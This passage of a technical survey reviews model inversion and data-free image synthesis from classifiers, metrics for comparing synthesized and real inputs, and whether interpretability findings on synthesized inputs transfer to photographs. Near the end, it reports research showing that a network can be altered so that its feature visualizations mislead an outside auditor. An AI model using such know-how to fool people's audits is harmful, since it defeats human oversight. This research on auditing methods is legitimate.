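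Networks with no generative training have since produced much better pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP to turn captions into detailed images in 100 optimization steps. They wrote the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all the layers together rather than adjusting each pixel separately, so a single change could affect a large area. They also shifted the image randomly, added noise and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. They conclude that models like CLIP contain much richer generative knowledge than people had recognized.

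Fort and Whitaker's own comparison suggests a more modest conclusion, that CLIP supplied the content of the images but needed a separate prior to make them look natural. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Shifts, noise and the use of several models added some structure, but the image looked natural only with the sum of resolutions, which acts as a prior about natural images. Without it, CLIP scored noise-like patterns just as highly. The content must have come from CLIP, since nothing else in the method connects the words "volcanic eruption" with a plume of ash. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason, which is hard to explain if generative ability comes automatically with discriminative training.

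### Robust classifiers as image generators

Adversarial training changes a classifier's behaviour near its training images. Instead of the loss on the image x, it minimizes the average of

max over δ: L(f(x + δ), y)

where δ is any change to the pixels below a set size. At each step, the training software searches for the small change that most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the altered image. The resulting network, called a robust classifier, is much harder to mislead with changes that people can barely see.

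Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found that inverting a robust classifier gives natural-looking images without a smoothness penalty. Their ImageNet images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The score is higher when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features of synthesized and real images, scoring 7.4 to their 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the contrast to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too. Their network was only 45% accurate, so good inversions do not require an especially accurate classifier.

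However, the method still used real data, because each search started from a random draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real images of the class, and stayed within a set distance of that start. The starting point can greatly affect the results. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of starting the search on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier called WEAT, using the same weights for both. Its FID was 30.74 with starting images based on principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of images varies, and 177.92 with the starting procedure used for other models in the comparison.

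Adversarial training doesn't remove the logit-shift objection either, because its loss also depends only on the class probabilities. It does add some information about scale. In the two-dimensional example, suppose δ can move each point by up to 0.5. The worst move is straight towards the other class, so the centres are effectively 0.5 closer to the boundary. The best linear classifier's weight on x₁ becomes 2(m − 0.5)/v, where m is the centre's distance from the boundary and v is the variance. The weight is 1 for the first dataset and 1.75 for the third, because a fixed disturbance matters less when the classes are farther apart. It is also 1 for the second dataset, so it still doesn't reveal the shift of 10 along x₂.

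Researchers disagree about why robust classifiers invert so well. *MAGIC* (2022) cites one group who think that adversarial training teaches higher-level features, and another who conjecture that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) explains the effect by treating adversarial training as a form of energy-based learning. Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the logits less steep. In an ordinary classifier, an adversarial change to an image shifted its energy for the correct label by 10.18 on average, which changes the implied density by a factor of about 26,000. Standard adversarial training reduced the shift to 1.46, a factor of about 4. This fits the idea that robust training makes the search less likely to end in noise, but a smoother density isn't necessarily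 accurate.

### Training a classifier to model p(x)

The direct way to fix g is to include p(x) in training. Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model, or JEM, maximizes log p(y|x) + log p(x). The second term depends on g, so adding a function to every logit is no longer free. Its gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw those samples, the training software repeatedly moves an image x a small step towards lower energy and adds noise:

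x ← x − (η/2) ∇E(x) + noise

where E(x) = −log Σ_y exp f_y(x) and η is the step size.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained one network to both classify and generate CIFAR-10 images. It reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the same kind of network trained only to classify, and an FID of 38.4, compared with 25.32 for a specialized generator (lower is better). They also started from noise and changed the image until a model confidently classified it as a car. The joint model produced images with visible car features, while a robust classifier's images had some structure but were unrealistic.

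Training regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. The reported Inception Score of 8.76 counted only the 10% of samples with the most confident labels; samples drawn without using labels scored 7.82. The learned density was only a fair guide to whether an image came from the training distribution. A random CIFAR-10 image had a higher density than a photograph of a house number 67% of the time, and a higher density than a celebrity's face 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An ordinary classifier's confidence did much better on the house numbers, at 93%, but worse on the faces, at 62%.

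Later joint models are better at both classification and generation. The strongest one in Jiang and colleagues' comparison had 96.03% accuracy and an FID of 17.38. Their own method combines joint and adversarial training, and they tested it with parts of the objective removed. With only the robust classification loss, the FID was 173.53. Adding a term that lowers the energy gap between real and adversarial images reduced it to 42.57, and also adding the p(x) term reduced it to 39.67. The run with only the classification loss collapsed after 41 passes over the data, so its FID may exaggerate the benefit of the added terms, but the results suggest that good samples came mainly from those terms.

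Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, also isolated the effect of the objective. They trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the weight on log p(x), from none of the objective to all of it. On six tests of agreement with human vision, such as whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture, the best networks always had an intermediate weight. This suggests that ordinary training does not already give a network a good model of its inputs, because the extra term would then have made little difference. However, the tests measure resemblance to people, not fidelity to the training distribution. Nearly all of this work concerns images, and according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have hardly tried joint energy models on other kinds of data.

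The most realistic images so far come from a method that does not learn the full density. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a robust classifier and train it further to distinguish real images from images that a gradient search has altered so that the network classifies them as real. They report that on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, their largest model matches a recent autoregressive generator and beats strong diffusion models. The search starts from an auxiliary collection of images for the best quality, although in training it can also start from noise.

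*Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* had shown earlier that this kind of training learns the support of the data distribution, meaning which inputs can occur, but not how common each one is. Yin, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their joint objective. At the optimum, E(x) is zero for every input in the support, so the implied density is the same for all of them. Suppose 99% of the cats in a training set are tabbies and 1% are hairless. A network at the optimum would give tabby and hairless cats the same density, and the share of hairless cats among its samples would depend on the starting images and the search.

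## Measuring how closely synthesized inputs match the training distribution

Most of the results so far concern how useful synthesized images are, for example for training a student or choosing a range for rounding. Useful images need not resemble the training data, so researchers also compare the two directly. They use many measures, and the same images can score very well on one and very badly on another.

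Quality, coverage and proportion are useful to measure separately. Suppose a training set contains 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs. Synthesized images have high quality if each could pass for a photograph from this set. They have high coverage if every kind of photograph in the set has a synthesized counterpart, including rare kinds such as a cat asleep in a sink. They have the right proportions if nine in ten show cats, and if black cats appear as often as they do in the training set. A thousand copies of one sharp picture of a cat have perfect quality, but almost no coverage and the wrong proportions.

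Nearly all the measures below compare synthesized images with real ones, so researchers test inversion on networks whose training data they have. An analyst without data has to assume that the method works equally well on a different network.

### Similarity to the nearest training image

One test pairs each training image with the synthesized image closest to it and scores the pairs. A common score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. *Revealing Model Biases* (Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou, 2023) applies it to Haim and colleagues' attack on networks trained on 100 or 500 images. It averages only the ten best pairs, because most of the reconstructions were poor. With 500 training images, such an average can be excellent even if the attack missed the other 490. The paper also reports that people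 were still needed to judge the results on MNIST.

Averaging distances in the other direction, from each synthesized image to its nearest training image, hides a different failure, a lack of variety. An attack that returns 100 near-copies of one training photograph gets the same average distance as one that recovers 100 different photographs equally well. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) raises this objection to both average distance and average recognition accuracy.

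Closeness to particular training examples is also the wrong measure of whether synthesized inputs match the distribution. A new photograph of a cat comes from the training distribution even if it looks unlike every cat in the training set. Yin and colleagues looked up the nearest training images for some of their synthesized handheld computers and found clear differences. They took this as a sign that DeepInversion had captured the distribution rather than memorized examples. The differences do rule out copying, but they don't show that the images match the distribution, because static also differs from its nearest training image.

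### Inception Score and Fréchet distance

The Inception Score uses Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, as a judge. If p(y|x) is the judge's class probabilities for image x, and p(y) is their average over all the synthesized images, the score is

exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x), p(y)))

The Inception Score rises from a minimum of 1 towards a maximum equal to the number of classes (1,000 for ImageNet) as the labels assigned to the images become more confident and more varied. A set with one confidently classified image per class achieves the maximum, however many times the whole set is copied. The calculation doesn't use real images, so it can't detect whether the synthesized ones differ from them. The robust classifier that beat BigGAN on this score had a Fréchet distance about five times as high as BigGAN's, and lower is better on that measure.

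The Fréchet distance does use real images. Inception turns every image into a list of features, and the distance compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the real images' features with the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the synthesized ones:

‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)², with σ and σ̂ the standard deviations.

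Two very different sets of images can have a distance of zero. Suppose one feature equals −1 for every real cat and +1 for every real dog, with equal numbers of each, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. If half the synthesized images have the value 0, a quarter have −1.41 and a quarter have +1.41, their mean and variance are also 0 and 1, but half of them are midway between cat and dog and none of them matches a real animal.

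Synthesized images can also be useful for distillation despite a poor Fréchet distance. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the Fréchet distance of its CIFAR-10 images as not very satisfactory, yet reports that its method produced better students than the methods it was compared with.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall separate two causes of a poor score that a single number combines, which are unrealistic synthesized images and kinds of real images that the synthesized set lacks. Precision is the share of synthesized images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image, where each ball lies in feature space and just reaches that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the synthesized images. Coverage, a later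 alternative to recall, is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one synthesized image.

An outlier in the real data can make precision misleadingly high. Suppose four real images have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2 and 20, and k = 1. The first three balls have a radius of 1, but the ball around 20 has a radius of 18, because its nearest neighbour is at 2. If every synthesized image has the value 10, they all fall inside that large ball and precision is 100%. Recall is 0%, because the balls around identical synthesized images have a radius of zero, and coverage is 25%.

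Something similar seems to happen with real networks. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) computed these measures from the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Random noise had slightly higher precision than the paper's synthesized images but far lower recall and coverage. Noise images tend to have nearly identical features, so one large ball may contain them all.

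Coverage has the opposite weakness, because adding images of static to a set never lowers it. It also depends on the number of images. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) starts from a few real CIFAR-10 images and synthesizes more. The real images had perfect quality, but their coverage was only 0.18 because there were so few of them. Images from a standard generator reached 0.29, and those from the paper's method reached 0.42. So more than half of the training images had no synthesized image nearby, even though the method used some real data.

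### DeepInversion on ImageNet

In 2019, Yin and colleagues evaluated DeepInversion's ImageNet pictures in several ways, and the results still illustrate how measures can disagree. They inverted a ResNet-50 and checked how often other ImageNet classifiers assigned the images to the intended class. For comparison, they ran the same check on images made using only the class loss and image prior.

| Classifier | DeepInversion | Class loss and image prior only |
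|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the inverted network | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

This test detects patterns that influence only the network used to make them. Most images made without the saved statistics fail it, and most DeepInversion images pass.

But 94.4% is too high for a faithful sample. A standard ResNet-18 classifies only 69.8% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, because the photographs include odd angles, clutter and several objects at once. DeepInversion's images are evidently easier to classify. Yin and colleagues also noticed that their images had similar colours and simplified backgrounds. Grass was plain green and ocean plain blue, for example, while a bear's head was detailed. They suggest that a classifier keeps the details that identify an object and little else.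 If so, some of the missing variety is due to the network rather than the search.

DeepInversion's images had an Inception Score of 60.6, compared with 6.2 without the saved statistics and 178.0 for BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet itself. DeepInversion also scored higher than some weaker generators, including one at 52.5, though those made smaller images.

Yin and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 140,000 synthesized images. After 250 epochs (passes over the data), it reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs, 3.5 points below its teacher's 77.26%. That run also used mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and they did not report a run on real images with the same settings, so the fairer comparison is between students trained for 90 epochs. The last column below comes from a separate experiment in which they removed half of a ResNet-50's filters and retrained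 it on each kind of image.

| Images | Student after 90 epochs | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 69.8% |
| COCO photographs | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| BigGAN | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepInversion | 68.0% | 55.9% |

After 90 epochs, the student trained on synthesized images scored 8.1 points lower than one trained on ImageNet photographs. Part of that gap may be due to quantity, since there were more photographs (215,000) than synthesized images. The student also scored 4.3 points lower than one trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Quantity can't explain that gap, because the COCO student had only 127,000 images.

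The COCO result also shows why a student's accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. The teacher never trained on COCO, whose photographs do not follow ImageNet's classes or their frequencies, yet a student trained on them was more accurate than one trained on images designed to imitate ImageNet. A student needs inputs on which the teacher's outputs are informative. DAFL's unrecognizable images met that requirement on CIFAR-10, and so did Heo and Choi's images of only airplanes, although their student had already trained on ImageNet.

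Neither BigGAN's nor DeepInversion's images are better for every task. BigGAN's images have about three times the Inception Score of DeepInversion's, but the student trained on BigGAN's images did four points worse. In the pruning experiment, BigGAN's images did seven points better, though that experiment used a deeper version of BigGAN and the numbers of images differed. Adaptive DeepInversion raised the pruned network's accuracy to 60.7%, so a lack of variety probably caused much of DeepInversion's original deficit.

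### Judges that share the same training data

Recognition by other networks is convincing only if they don't share the inverted network's mistakes. Patterns that exploit one network's weaknesses often transfer to others trained on the same data for the same task, although *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces, defends the test on the grounds that such patterns should not transfer.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined how attacks on face recognizers are evaluated. These attacks usually search the inputs of an image generator trained on other faces, so their results look like people but may not resemble the target. The standard evaluation checks for resemblance with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs to recognize the same people. Ho and colleagues instead showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose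 model that accepts images and text, together with four real photographs of the target. In a test on pairs of real photographs, Gemini labeled 93.84% of same-person pairs and 4.41% of different-person pairs as matches.

For one attack on a ResNet-18, the standard judge accepted 91.39% of the reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 28.37%. Across the 27 combinations of attack and network tested, the standard judge accepted up to 99% of the images that Gemini rejected. The two disagreed most on an attack whose generator was trained on faces in artworks, where the standard judge accepted 72.50% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 1.56%.

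To test whether the standard judge accepts faces indiscriminately, Ho and colleagues gave it photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names. It accepted 0.94% of these, compared with 89.04% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. They conclude that many reconstructions contain adversarial patterns that work on both classifiers. Some of the rejected reconstructions may also partly resemble the target, unlike the photographs of strangers, so adversarial patterns may not explain the whole difference. Gemini could be wrong too, though Ho and colleagues report that it agrees well with human judges. Even so, the gap is much too large to rely on the standard judge alone.

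The same concern applies to DeepInversion's 94.4%, since all the classifiers used to evaluate its images were trained on ImageNet. People can recognize the images too, so they are clearly not just adversarial patterns, but agreement among four ImageNet classifiers is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones would be.

A measure can be circular more directly if it uses quantities the search optimized. DeepInversion adjusts its images until the mean and variance of each channel match the saved values. A low Fréchet distance computed from the same network's features would then partly confirm that the optimizer had worked. Using Inception's features reduces this problem but does not remove it when both networks learned from ImageNet. Yin and colleagues' evidence that Adaptive DeepInversion widens coverage has this weakness, because they plotted the images in the feature space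 of a ResNet-50, the same kind of network they had inverted. Tong and colleagues found that real and synthesized images had different features in CLIP, and then drew their search targets from a model of the real features. We would therefore expect better agreement in those features even if the images had not become more realistic.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested for this circularity by reconstructing 100 photographs from the features of different networks and scoring the results with each network. The networks generally gave the highest scores to reconstructions made from their own features, including some in which people saw only noise. Networks with a different kind of training gave more reliable scores. DINO, which learns from images without labels or captions, scored reconstructions from adversarially trained CLIP models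 above those from ordinary CLIP, as people would.

### Model metamers

Metamers are colours that have different physical spectra but look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks to test them as models of human vision and hearing. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded its activations at one layer. They then changed the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations there. All later layers depend only on that one, so they matched too, and the network classified both images the same way.

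Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random training images matched each other. For accepted metamers, the correlation was typically close to 1. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories, such as bird or chair. People did well on metamers from early layers, because these looked much like the original photographs. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers of ten ordinary image classifiers, and many of those metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results.

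Metamers are a severe problem for any measure based on one network's features. Suppose we made a late-layer metamer for every photograph in a training set and compared the two sets using the activations at that layer. The Fréchet distance would be almost zero, precision, recall and coverage would be almost perfect, and the proportions would be right, even though the metamers could all look like static. DeepInversion's target for the same layer is much looser, since it only requires a batch to match each channel's mean and variance.

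Two checks would expose the static. The first is to compare activations throughout the network, which is safer than comparing only the last layers because earlier layers do not have to match and generally didn't. The second is to test the inputs on other networks, which mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, the other networks' average accuracy closely followed that of people. This seems to contradict Ho and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Feather and colleagues averaged over dozens of networks and asked for a broad category, whereas the face attacks targeted one person's identity and were judged by a single network with the same training set.

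Metamers do not show that a network lacks information about what photographs look like. The original photograph is also a solution, since it produces the required activations, but the search might be more likely to find others. Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any image prior in their main experiments. Adding a smoothness penalty made one network's metamers easier to recognize, though they were still much harder to recognize than photographs. Adversarial training of the network helped more, as it did for the image synthesis described earlier.

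### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find large differences between real and synthesized inputs. Kim and colleagues measured the excess noise described earlier by comparing frequency spectra, which can be computed from the pixels without a neural network. The spectrum of a photograph is concentrated in low frequencies, which correspond to gradual changes across the image. Images from TexQ, a data-free quantization method published in 2023, had a nearly even spectrum, like that of white noise. Comparing spectra is a good test for excess noise, but blurred static could pass it without resembling a photograph.

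*D4C* (2025) compared images synthesized from CLIP with real photographs of bananas, jeeps and pizzas. In CLIP's feature space, the photographs formed three separate groups, but images synthesized by methods based on saved statistics or patch similarity formed one tight cluster, much like Gaussian noise. The parts of each synthesized image were also too alike, without the contrast between object and background found in real photographs. Three classes are a small sample, but jeeps and pizzas look so different that the choice of classes is unlikely to explain the failure to separate them.

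Heo and Choi measured the teacher's confidence on 10,000 images. Its confidence varied widely for real CIFAR-10 images but was almost always close to 100% for images from ordinary inversion and Sparse Model Inversion, which fits the finding that DeepInversion's images are too easy. Patch Rebirth Inversion produced a spread of confidence similar to that of real images. However, a matching spread is weak evidence of fidelity, because Patch Rebirth Inversion's images show only a quarter of the patches and so plainly do not look like the training data.

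A more general test is to train a new classifier to tell real inputs from synthesized ones. The classifier can use any difference between them, so researchers don't have to choose a feature in advance. Choi and colleagues' classifier separated MimiQ's images from real ones almost perfectly. Such a result shows that the distributions differ, but not that the difference matters, since a faint grain in every synthesized image would be enough to tell them apart.

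### How balanced synthesis hides class frequencies

Even perfect images of every class can give a false picture of the training distribution. Suppose one hospital trains a classifier on 9,900 healthy scans and 100 scans with tumours, and another hospital uses 5,000 of each. An analyst then inverts each network to synthesize 500 scans of each class. If the inversion works perfectly and each class looks the same at both hospitals, the two synthesized sets will be equivalent. Scans with tumours will make up 50% of both sets, although they made up only 1% of the first hospital's training data.

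For the first hospital, precision and coverage could both be close to 100%, because every synthesized scan is realistic and every kind of real scan has a counterpart. With a judge that is always certain and correct about these two classes, the Inception Score would be 2.00 for the synthesized scans and 1.06 for the hospital's real ones, so the scans with the wrong class frequencies would score higher. A Fréchet distance would reveal the error, but calculating it requires the real scans. With a single feature that equals 1 for tumours and 0 otherwise, the distance would be 0.40 for the first hospital and 0 for the second.

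The learned weights do contain some information about the frequencies. In the two-dimensional classifier described earlier, with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), making class A 99 times as common as class B raises the constant b from 0 to log 99, or about 4.6. But equally common classes centred at (−1.3, 0) and (−3.3, 0) would give the same w and b, so an analyst can't tell from these values whether A is more common or both clouds are in a different place.

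Saved batch-normalization statistics could resolve this, because they are averages over the training images in their true proportions. A channel that outputs 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy scans would have a saved mean of 0.01 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. An analyst might estimate the class frequencies by varying the mix of classes until the batch reproduced the saved means. If they kept the classes balanced for the first hospital, DeepInversion's penalty would push the tumour images to look less like tumours. DeepInversion's published tests would not have shown this problem, because the classes are equally common in CIFAR-10 and nearly so in ImageNet.

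## Do mechanisms found on synthesized inputs hold on real data?

The measures above compare sets of inputs, but an analyst who wants to understand a network cares more about how it processes them. Synthesized images with plain backgrounds and the wrong class frequencies might activate the same mechanisms as photographs, even if more realistic ones do not.

### What it means for a mechanism to transfer

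Suppose an analyst inverts a classifier to get images of cats, records its activations on them, and finds a group of neurons that seems to detect ears. The mechanism transfers to real data if it meets three conditions:

- The same neurons are active on photographs of cats.
- Removing them changes the output about as much for photographs as for synthesized images.
- The description "these neurons detect ears" correctly predicts how the network responds to photographs.

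A mechanism can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Neurons can be active without affecting the output. If the neurons actually detect fur, removing them would lower the cat score for both kinds of image, even though the description is wrong.

Two inputs can also get the same output by different routes. Take a network that computes a cat score from two features,

score = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 3)

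where x₁ measures how ear-like the shapes in an image are and x₂ measures how striped it is. In photographs of cats x₂ never exceeds 3, so the second neuron is silent. An analyst now starts from static with features (−1, 4) and searches for an image with a score of 2. The first neuron is off, and a small change to x₁ doesn't turn it on, so gradient descent leaves x₁ alone and raises x₂ to 5.

| Image | Features | Score | Without the first neuron | Without the second neuron |
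|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Synthesized image | (−1, 5) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The analyst would conclude from the synthesized image that the network recognizes cats by their stripes. The network does respond to stripes that strong, but it doesn't use them to classify photographs of cats. Saved activation statistics would steer the search away from x₂ = 5 if such values were rare in the whole training set. They would help less if horses often had such values, because the saved averages cover all classes together.

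The metamers and misaligned attention heads described earlier, from Feather and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, are similar cases in real networks.

### What people learn from synthesized images

The best-studied way to interpret a network with synthesized inputs is feature visualization, which changes an image to maximize the activation of one unit inside the network, often a channel averaged over all positions. Researchers then look at the image and describe what the unit detects. The main argument for this method is that it can separate features that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit detects, but a synthesized image might contain only eyes.

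*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesized images help people predict a unit's response to photographs. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated a unit of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with photographs as references. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesized images. Experts did no better than lay people, and units chosen for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

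Photographs had an advantage as references because the images to be judged were also ImageNet photographs. This is fair here, since the aim is to predict how the network treats real data. But 82% probably overstates how well the descriptions would do in general, because Borowski and colleagues made the task easy by using photographs with extreme activations.

The difference disappeared on a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a square placed where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. They asked people which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, about 67% with synthesized ones, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a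 mixture. Synthesized images were therefore no worse than photographs, but they didn't show the special advantage their supporters had claimed. References of any kind added only about seven points, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment with online workers, and photographs again helped more than synthesized images.

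These studies used one fairly old network, but newer ones may be no easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar experiment on nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets improved interpretability, and the latest designs seemed less interpretable than older ones.

### Whether the same units respond

People might do badly with synthesized images because the images are hard to describe, even if the network processes them normally. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, avoided this problem by comparing activations directly. For each class in Inception V1, they synthesized an image that maximized the class's unit in the last layer. They then measured the rank correlation between its activations and those of photographs of the same class, layer by layer. To put the correlations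 on a common scale, they calculated

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

where r_vis is the correlation between the visualization and photographs of its class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If r_same is 0.50, r_diff is 0.30 and r_vis is 0.32, for example, the score is 0.1.

The score was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of a cat activated the units about as differently from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose in the last third, as expected when the search maximizes a unit at the end. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and colours. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that respond to parts of objects, and a picture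 meant to explain how the network represents cats should activate those layers as photographs of cats do.

This is strong evidence that these images fail the first condition, but it covers one network and one synthesis method. Unlike DeepInversion, that method doesn't match saved activation statistics, so DeepInversion's images might do better. *VITAL* (2025), a later visualization method, makes activations in earlier layers match their distribution on real reference images, so it needs real data.

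A result from continual learning suggests that matching saved statistics doesn't completely remove the difference between synthesized and real inputs. In *Always Be Dreaming*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021) taught a network ten CIFAR-100 classes and then ten more, reminding it of the first ten with images synthesized under a penalty for departing from the saved statistics. After the second stage, they compared average activations just before the final layer. Real images of the old classes were farther from synthesized images of the same classes than from real images of the new ones. Part of this distance must come from the training itself, because the old-class images in the second stage were all synthetic and the new-class images were all real, so the network could separate old from new by detecting synthesis. Changing the training losses greatly reduced the distance.

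Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer could create such a difference deliberately. They altered a network so that the visualizations of its last-layer units showed patterns belonging to other units, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The added components changed how the network processed synthesized images but hardly changed how it processed photographs, much like the second neuron in the cat example. A developer could use this method to mislead an outside auditor who relied on visualizations.

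### What a unit's maximum leaves out

Even an accurate picture of a unit's favourite input is little help in predicting its other responses. For example, two units could both have activations that rise from 0 to 1 as their input x goes from 0 to 1, but one might stay near 0 until x is almost 1, while the other jumps to nearly 1 as soon as x leaves 0. Both units have the same maximum and minimum, but at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is near 0 and the second's is near 1.

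Geirhos and colleagues prove that if we know only a unit's most and least activating inputs and its activations on them, no method of predicting its activation on other inputs is guaranteed to do better than always guessing halfway between those two activations. This remains true even if we also know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its activation never falls as its inputs rise.

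The theorem is less damaging to model inversion than to feature visualization. An analyst with the weights can compute a unit's response to any input, and inversion can supply thousands of inputs with different activations. But the analyst still needs to know which of these resemble the inputs the network normally receives.

### Pruning as an indirect test

Pruning tests something closer to the second condition, because many methods estimate how much removing each filter would harm the output. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −gw, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. If the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.04, the loss would rise by about 0.02. The gradient depends on the input, so a filter may seem important on photographs and useless on synthesized images.

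Yin and colleagues used estimates of this kind in the pruning experiment mentioned earlier, on a ResNet-50 that was 76.1% accurate on ImageNet. They used the same source of images to rank the filters and to finetune the pruned network for 30 epochs.

| Images | Half the filters removed | A fifth removed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 69.8% | 74.9% |
| COCO photographs | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| BigGAN | 63.0% | 73.7% |
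| Adaptive DeepInversion | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepInversion | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| No finetuning | 1.9% | 16.6% |

The 9-point gap between ImageNet photographs and Adaptive DeepInversion does not show how well the synthesized images selected filters, because the same images were also used for finetuning. With half its filters removed and no finetuning, the network scored only 1.9%, so finetuning added more than 50 points in every case. The synthesized images may have selected exactly the right filters but worked less well for finetuning, or they may have selected poor filters and finetuning largely repaired the loss. The number of images also matters, which probably explains why PASCAL VOC did worst despite consisting of real photographs. It had only 9,900 images, compared with 100,000 from ImageNet.

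Finetuning alone can produce large gaps. *NaturalInversion* (2023) ranked the filters of a ResNet-34 by the size of their weights, which requires no images, so every version of the network lost the same filters. Accuracy still depended on which synthesized images the network was finetuned on. With 90% of the filters removed, DAFL's images gave 58.34% on CIFAR-10, and the paper reports improvements of up to 11 points from its own images. In object detection, *Data-Free Backbone Fine-Tuning for Pruned Neural Networks* (2023) found a larger gap between synthesized and original images after removing 30% or 40% of the network than after removing 10% or 20%. Yin and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, but heavier pruning also leaves more for the network to relearn, so a growing gap doesn't show whether the two kinds of image selected different filters.

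A fairer experiment would rank a network's filters once on synthesized images and once on photographs, prune a copy using each ranking, then finetune both copies on the same photographs. Any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the ranking. Similar accuracy would not necessarily mean that the synthesized images activate the same mechanisms as photographs, because pruning does not require realistic images. *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) used computer-generated fractals to remove half of a network's weights and lost only one to three points of accuracy. Some weights may matter for almost any structured image, so they would survive pruning even if the images did not activate the mechanisms that recognize cats.

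ZeroQ provides somewhat cleaner evidence, because Cai and colleagues compared the layers' sensitivity to rounding without any finetuning in between, and synthesized and real images gave similar rankings. This supports the second condition for whole layers, but each layer takes part in many mechanisms, and the rankings could be similar for layers even if the results for individual filters differed.

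### One neuron with several apparent meanings

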